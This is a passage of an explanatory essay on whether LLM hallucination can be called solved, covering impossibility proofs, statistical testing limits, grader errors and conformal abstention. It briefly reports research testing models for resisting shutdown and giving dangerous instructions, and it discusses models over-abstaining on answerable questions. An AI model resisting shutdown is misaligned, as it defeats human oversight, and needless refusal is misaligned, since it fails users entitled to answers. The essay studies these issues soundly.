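A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that models are often overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will therefore withhold some correct answers and still give some wrong ones.

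These findings are about particular models and methods, and developers can improve on them, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show. None of the theorems here limits how well a model can recognise gaps in its knowledge of birthdays or court cases.

### What "statistically negligible" presupposes

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. That truth cannot be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model with no errors. They also prove that the probability of meeting one of those failures can be made arbitrarily small.

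The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about once in a million queries (1/2^20).

The proof uses a simple program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data. If a question matches a stored one, it repeats the stored answer. Otherwise, it outputs nothing. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question users are likely to ask. Its only errors are then blank replies, which most people would regard as abstentions.

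This works only under demanding conditions. The answers in the training data must all be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions. The proof also treats correct answers as fixed, although some change over time, such as the answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, and many real questions are longer. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about language, no learning method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Language has patterns that a model can exploit, although they help little with facts like a stranger's birthday. Because of these patterns, the researchers do not conclude that real models need this much data.

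Even if a developer met all these conditions, the errors would be negligible only for the questions used to define the probability. Suppose a model's error rate is 0.1% on queries from its training distribution, and no question is more than 100 times as common among a lawyer's queries as in that distribution. The model's error rate on the lawyer's queries is then guaranteed only to be no more than 10%. If the lawyer asks questions that never occur in the training distribution, there is no guarantee.

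Suzuki and colleagues argue that such errors are acceptable by comparing them with data compression. Claude Shannon showed that a code can be much shorter if it handles only the likely messages, and engineers accept a small risk of losing an unlikely one. Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a risk is negligible depends on the application. The comparison is least convincing for specialists, whose work may consist largely of unlikely cases.

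Suzuki and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the diagonal argument cannot explain the hallucinations people encounter. A real model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so it can receive only finitely many. In principle, a table could hold the right answer to each, although it would be far too large to build. When a chatbot invents a court case, the cause must be its data, its training or its lack of a search tool.

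### Which meaning of "solved" each proof excludes

| Result | Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The truth may be any computable function, and the model has to answer | One training method that leaves no errors whatever the truth is |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model has to answer yes or no | Being right about every program |
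| Coverage theorem (Imamura) | The system may abstain but always has to reply | Never being wrong while answering every question that has a proof or refutation |
| Breadth theorem (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model learns only from valid text | Never producing a falsehood while being able to produce every truth |

If "solved" means that a model never states a falsehood, the diagonal and halting results rule this out only for models that have to answer. Under the coverage and breadth theorems, a model can meet this standard, but only if it leaves some questions unanswered or some truths unsaid.

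If "solved" means that every false statement carries a usable warning, a system can achieve this if it also puts warnings on some correct answers. It cannot flag every wrong answer and no correct ones across all questions. Suppose a model answered every halting question yes or no and flagged exactly the wrong answers. Reversing those answers would make it right every time, which Turing proved impossible. None of the four results shows how many unnecessary warnings a model would need on ordinary factual questions.

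None of these proofs rules out a low error rate on a specified kind of query. They show that failures exist, sometimes infinitely many, but not how often users will encounter them, which is what a measured rate depends on. OpenAI's Is-It-Valid bound does give a minimum rate, but a model can avoid it by abstaining more often than its training text does.

Carbon's rate of just under 5% wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is therefore consistent with all of these proofs, as a rate of 0.1% would be. Anyone disputing such a figure needs evidence about the test, such as faulty grading or questions that differ from the ones people ask at work.

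## Deciding whether an error rate can support "solved"

None of the proofs rules out a low error rate, so the dispute over "solved" is about how low a rate a test can establish and whether that rate is low enough for the people who rely on the answers.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system answers 300 questions and a careful checker finds no errors. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time will occasionally get through 300 questions by luck. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

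- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a test finds no errors in n independent answers, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 error-free answers support "below 1%", and 30,000 support "below 0.01%". A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 300 answers supports only "below 1.6%".

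The answers have to be independent. If a tester takes 300 answers from 30 long conversations, and an early mistake tends to spoil the rest of a conversation, the test is closer to 30 trials than 300. Thirty trials without an error can only support an upper limit of 10% on the error rate.

The developer must also report every test. Suppose it tries ten versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1%. The chance that at least one answers 300 questions without an error is about 40%. If the developer publishes only that result, it will make its model seem better than it is.

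### How grading mistakes limit the result

Suppose a grader catches a share s of the real errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the correct answers. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate is:

e × s + (1 − e) × f

For a perfect system, e is 0 and the measured rate is f. If f is 0.5%, a test of 30,000 answers would show 150 errors, all made by the grader. Such errors can occur when the grader looks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list, so a failed match doesn't establish a hallucination.

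People can recheck 150 rejected answers in a few days. Errors the grader misses are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to look again at an answer that passed. If the grader catches only half of the errors, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

Testers can plant false answers to estimate how many errors a grader misses. The estimate depends on the kind of false answer they plant. In the legal experiment described earlier, GPT-5 caught every invented case but only 84% of the real cases that did not support the argument.

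People can also recheck a random sample of the answers that the grading software passed. If they recheck 300 and find no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the share of undetected errors, even if the software graded a million answers. To support a claimed error rate of 0.01%, people would therefore need to recheck about 30,000 answers and find no errors, or have strong separate evidence that the software almost never misses one.

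### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers faced the same difficulty when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

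Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how failure rates change as testers remove bugs. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the probability of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives even odds that the program will run for as long again without failing. If we count answers instead of hours, 30,000 answers without an error would give a 50% chance that the next 30,000 are also correct, and a 10% chance that the next 270,000 are.

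Other evidence can strengthen the case, but only to a limited extent. A developer might argue that its methods have always worked before. If all five past projects met their target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2) for n successes in n projects, gives a 6/7 (86%) probability that the next one will. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long further period without failures seems to be the only way to regain confidence. A new version of a language model can differ from the old one in far more ways than a repaired program differs from the original, so the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

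Unlike flight-control software, language models can be tested by putting millions of questions to many copies at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception, noting that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their standard in 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. But they added that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

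Most of the work in testing a chatbot is checking its answers. If each check takes five minutes, the 30,000 answers needed to support an error rate of 0.01% take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. To support a rate of 0.0001%, or one error in a million, people would have to check 3 million answers, which would take about 125 working years. A well-funded developer can establish the first rate by testing, but hardly the second.

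Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers could measure that reliability because telephone companies had run many copies for a long time. A chatbot's makers could collect similar evidence after release, but only if somebody checked a sample of its answers.

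### What a rate means for a document, a day or a fleet

A low error rate per claim can still mean a substantial chance of error in a longer document. If each citation in a brief has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Errors are rarely independent. An average of 0.2 false citations per brief could mean that 20% of briefs are affected, if no brief ever has more than one, or only 1%, if a brief's citations are either all sound or all false. The Avianca brief contained several invented cases, which suggests that errors tend to come in groups, and HalluHard found that some models repeat their own early mistakes. When errors cluster, most clients are unaffected but a few are badly harmed. A small test also becomes less informative, because a sample of 50 briefs may contain none of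 the bad ones.

The number of queries also matters. At an error rate of 0.1%, a clinic that asks 50 questions a day will get one false answer every 20 days on average, while a service that handles a billion questions a day will give a million false answers in that day. The clinic's doctors may regard the model as reliable while the company that runs the service faces a constant stream of complaints about the same model.

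A single rate also gives every error the same weight. A clinic might tolerate a wrong publication date in 1% of answers but not a wrong dose in 0.1%, so it would need separate limits for the two.

Aviation regulators start from the harm they will accept. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A law firm could do the same. If it files 1,000 briefs a year with 20 citations each and will accept one false citation a year, it needs an error rate of one in 20,000, or 0.005%. To support that rate, a test would have to check 60,000 citations and find none false.

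The firm's own checks make the target easier to reach. If its lawyers catch 95% of false citations before filing, a drafting tool with an error rate of 0.1% would be good enough, and a test of 3,000 citations with no false ones would support that rate. The firm would then rely mostly on its lawyers to keep false citations out of its filings.

### Why a rate may not carry over to other questions

Littlewood and Strigini caution that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

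With language models, too, a rule that keeps errors below a target on one data set can fail on another. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) chose rules for when a model should abstain that met a target error rate on one data set, then applied them to another where the target was hard to meet. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Methods that adjusted the rule as results came in failed on the same 14. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, but greater size would not make an error rate measured on encyclopedia questions apply to tax law.

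A tester who has measured a separate error rate for each group of questions can recalculate the average for a new mix, as in the earlier example of common and rare facts. This works only if the questions within each group stay much the same. People may also ask different questions as a system improves. If a lawyer who trusts a tool with simple research starts giving it unusual problems, last year's error rate would no longer apply to that lawyer's questions.

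### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from each test question than whether a single answer fails. A model's answers to the same question vary, so each question has its own probability of producing a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. This might be one in 50 for one question and one in 10,000 for another. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions grows predictably as the set gets larger.

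Their method assumes that the negative logarithm of this highest probability follows a power law, shrinking by the same factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. If the worst of 100 questions produces a failure 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time, the negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, a fall of one third. Repeating that fall gives 3.1 for 10,000 questions and 2.0 for 100,000, or failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test.

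Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for failures that may not have appeared in the test at all, but the margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across a range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk about a third of the time.

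The experiments tested whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances or make choices such as resisting shutdown. Jones and colleagues could recognise many of these behaviours from a particular phrase, keyword or multiple-choice answer. To apply the method to hallucination, a tester would have to check the facts in hundreds of answers to each question. The method may also work less well on consistent mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, that question has an elicitation probability near 100%, and milder failures on other questions may not help predict it.

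The method also requires the test questions to resemble the ones users will ask. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two sets of questions differ, and they acknowledge that people may use models in new settings as capabilities improve. Such a forecast is a good reason for a developer to delay a release or monitor it closely, but it is too imprecise to support a claim that a problem is solved.

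To fix rare failures, a developer also needs examples of them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding realistic examples efficiently. None of the earlier training methods tested did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. So finding rare failures still takes a lot of sampling.

### Trading answers for fewer errors

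A developer can reduce errors by having the system abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Researchers describe the result by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, usually the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold generally lowers both.

Some abstention is unavoidable if a model starts out less accurate than the target. Suppose it would get a share μ of all questions wrong if it answered everything, and the target for errors per attempt is α. If it abstains on a share A, it can have at most α × (1 − A) errors among its answers. At best, every question it declined was one it would have got wrong, which removes A errors. So μ ≤ α(1 − A) + A, which gives:

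A ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte calculated the minimum share of questions a model must decline to keep errors to 10% of the answers it gives. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, five open models got 44% wrong on average, so they would have to decline at least 38%. On NQ Open, which uses questions that people typed into Google, they got 80% wrong and would have to decline at least 78%. These figures assume that a model declines only questions it would get wrong. Confidence scores don't identify those questions perfectly, so real systems have to decline more.

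*When Should LLMs Abstain?* tested one abstention method on eleven models, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Before answering, each model listed the information it needed and rated its confidence in each item. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, and the models abstained on 12.3%. But 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same models had answered correctly without the procedure. Abstaining at random would have been worse, because about 87% of the withheld answers would have been right.

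Those results need confirmation because, with ordinary prompting, the small model Mistral 7B scored 89.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.0%, even though such models differ greatly on other tests.

Operators can change a threshold, whereas a model trained to abstain has a fixed tendency to answer and would be equally cautious for a hospital and a quiz website. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared a threshold method with three ways of training models to abstain, on three models and three sets of factual questions. When each method answered the same share of questions, the threshold method's average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower. The threshold method relied on a confidence estimate taken from inside the model, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't obtain.

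### Abstention with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a statistical guarantee applies. In the form that Kotte uses, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect questions like those users will ask, and have the model answer each one with a confidence score.
2. Check the answers.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the answers that would pass it, and add a margin for the size of the sample. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps the total below the limit.
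4. In use, give only the answers whose confidence is above that threshold.

For example, suppose the limit is 5% and a tester has 1,000 checked questions. At a threshold of 0.7, the system gives 700 answers, of which 35 are wrong. The measured rate is 5%, but adding the margin brings it to about 6.6%, so this threshold fails. At 0.8, the system gives 600 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The measured rate is 3.3%, or about 4.8% with the margin added, so this threshold passes.

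The guaranteed limit holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, though an unreliable confidence score makes the model abstain more often. But the method assumes that new questions come from the same source as the checked ones, and that the checks were right.

Readers also need to know whether the limit applies to all questions or only to those the system tries to answer. Some methods limit errors as a share of all questions. Under a 1% limit of this kind, a system could answer only a tenth of the questions and get a tenth of those answers wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead aims to limit errors as a share of attempted answers.

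Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate on rare, hard ones can be much higher. It also doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) write in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold for all prompts can be too lenient on hard prompts and too strict on easy ones. Their method varies the threshold with features of the prompt, and it came close to its target at each level of difficulty. But it returns a set of candidate answers, so the user still has to choose one.

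### How the guarantees have held up

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a 10% error limit holds when the mix of questions changes, using three small models answering multiple-choice questions. After a modest change, the standard method exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Salem and colleagues then set separate thresholds for different groups of questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. The researchers note that this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which follows from the rule of three. But the share of questions the two models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, one of them abstained on every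 question and the other still made slightly too many errors in its worst group.

Showing that the error rate is low in each of many small groups takes more checked answers, because each group needs its own sample. Even if every answer is correct, a sample needs at least 29 answers to support a 10% limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, and 299 to support a 1% limit. A hospital that wanted to support a 1% limit for each of 200 rare diseases would need about 60,000 checked answers, all of them correct.

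Abstaining too much also makes the error rate harder to measure, because estimates become unstable when a system answers very few questions (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026). If it answers 50 out of 1,000 and gets them all right, the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 6%. Methods that delete doubtful claims from a long answer can also remove too much. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that such a filter can meet its guarantee while leaving too few claims for the answer to be useful.

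The strongest warning is about how answers are checked. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a question into a database query. An automatic grader judged a query correct if it returned the same result as a reference query on one database, but queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. The researchers used the grader's verdicts to set a threshold that should have limited wrong answers to 10% of questions. When two database experts judged the answers without seeing those verdicts, the rate of wrong answers was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

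The experts disagreed with most of the rejections made by a stricter grader, which compared results on several databases, and they judged 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong. The guarantee was mathematically sound in both cases, but it limited how many answers the grader would reject, and the grader was often mistaken.

Kotte also tested a monitor that received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right. It certified the models on none of the 16 transfers between data sets, which was the correct result. This method avoids false assurance, but someone has to grade every answer, and a company that could do that cheaply would have less need for a guarantee.

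### The case for accepting an error rate

A demand for zero errors would rule out almost every useful technology. Aviation, telephony and air traffic control all depend on systems that sometimes fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite an American air traffic control system that was allowed to be unavailable for three seconds a year. Engineers who meet such a limit can reasonably say, without claiming perfection, that they have solved the problem.

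People also make mistakes, so the relevant comparison may be with whoever would otherwise do the work. Littlewood and Strigini argued that because surgeons are known to be fallible, a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce the risk to patients. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison in 2025 when he suggested that models probably hallucinate less often than people, though in more surprising ways.

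His comparison is plausible for some tasks but hard to test, because people and models would need to answer the same questions with the same tools, the same time limit and the same freedom to say "I don't know". Someone recalling obscure facts without notes would probably do badly against a current model, but a librarian with an afternoon and a good database might do much better.

The database study gives some evidence of how often people make mistakes in work that others treat as correct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues estimated that 17.5% of the benchmark's 508 questions had a defective reference query. That is about as high as the models' error rates in the same study, although the two figures measure different things. The benchmark was also not professional work for a client, who might have noticed the mistakes.

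The kind of error matters as well as the rate. A tired lawyer may misread a case but will seldom invent one with a judge, a date and a page number, as a model can. Offices have designed their checks to catch the mistakes people usually make, so a supervisor could miss more of a model's errors than a person's, even if the model makes fewer.

The best argument for accepting errors is that some are quick to catch. Suppose a correct answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour. The system is worth using as long as its error rate is below 10/(10 + 60), or 14%. Programmers are often in this position, because code that calls a non-existent function fails as soon as they run it. A model that is good enough for them could be far too unreliable for a barrister. If a wrong answer leads to 100 hours of extra work and a damaged reputation, the break-even error rate is below 0.17%.

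### The case against

Engineers in those other fields accept only error rates much lower than the ones developers publish for language models. Butler and Finelli classed anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as having low reliability. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, someone who asks it ten questions an hour will get a wrong answer every ten hours on average.

A failed telephone switch is also obvious, because the line goes dead. A hallucination usually looks like a correct answer, and the model's stated confidence may not help users spot it. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% while actual error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models tended to be most overconfident on the tasks where they were wrong most often. An error rate that users would accept if every mistake were obvious may therefore be too high for a language model.

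As errors become rarer, checking for them begins to feel like wasted effort. Someone who checks ten answers a day will find an error about once a day if 10% are wrong, but only once in 100 days if 0.1% are. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and readers catch 90% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.5% of answers. If the model improves to 1% wrong but readers relax and catch only 20%, that share rises to 0.8%, so users are worse off even though the model makes fewer errors.

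Growing trust could cancel out the gains from better models, depending on how people behave. Steven Schwartz's reliance on ChatGPT shows how misplaced trust can lead to harm. But Charlotin's count of court cases fell during 2026, which would be surprising if growing trust had cancelled out those gains. His count includes only errors that somebody noticed, however.

The remaining errors may also occur where they do the most damage. People rarely need to ask about facts they already know, and experts tend to consult a tool about unusual cases, which often belong to the long tail.

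A second model can catch some of these errors, but fewer than multiplying the two error rates would predict. If two models each get 1% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs don't fail independently because some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail as well. Suppose all the errors occur on the hardest 2% of questions, where each model is wrong half the time. Even if the models' errors are independent on those questions, both will be wrong on 0.5% of all questions, 50 times the simple estimate. Models trained on the same web pages may also repeat the same false claims.

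### What a defensible claim would specify

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. In the table's invented example, a manufacturer describes a chatbot that answers questions about a dishwasher.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
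| System | Version 3.2, with retrieval from the manual, at the settings customers use |
| Questions | 6,000 drawn at random from those customers asked in September 2026, each from a different customer |
| Definition of an error | Any statement that the manual contradicts or does not support |
| Coverage | 5,100 answered, 900 declined |
| Result | 12 answers with an error, or 0.24%; below 0.4% with 95% confidence |
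| Checking | Two people read every answer against the manual, and a third settled disagreements |
| Worst group | Electrical faults: 5 errors in 400 answers; below 2.7% with 95% confidence |
| Dangerous errors | None in 5,100 answers; below 0.06% with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | When the model, the manual or the kind of question changes |

The manufacturer should set its limits before the test, because almost any result can count as success if it chooses them afterwards. The 2023 forecast that hallucinations would be "largely" eliminated has the same problem. If the manufacturer sets limits of 0.5% for all errors and 0.1% for dangerous ones in advance, the results meet both.

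It also has to justify the limits by their consequences. With 10,000 answers a day, 0.24% means 24 customers receive false information. Most of them might only run the wrong programme. The limit for dangerous errors allows up to six a day, although the test found none. A manufacturer that considers six too many would need a larger test or a rule that sends every question about wiring to a person.

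The example leaves out what happened to the 900 customers whose questions the chatbot declined. If most of them reached a human adviser within minutes, the chatbot's refusals did them little harm. If they gave up, the manufacturer reduced its errors partly by failing 15% of its customers, and a fair account of the system would report that alongside the error rate.
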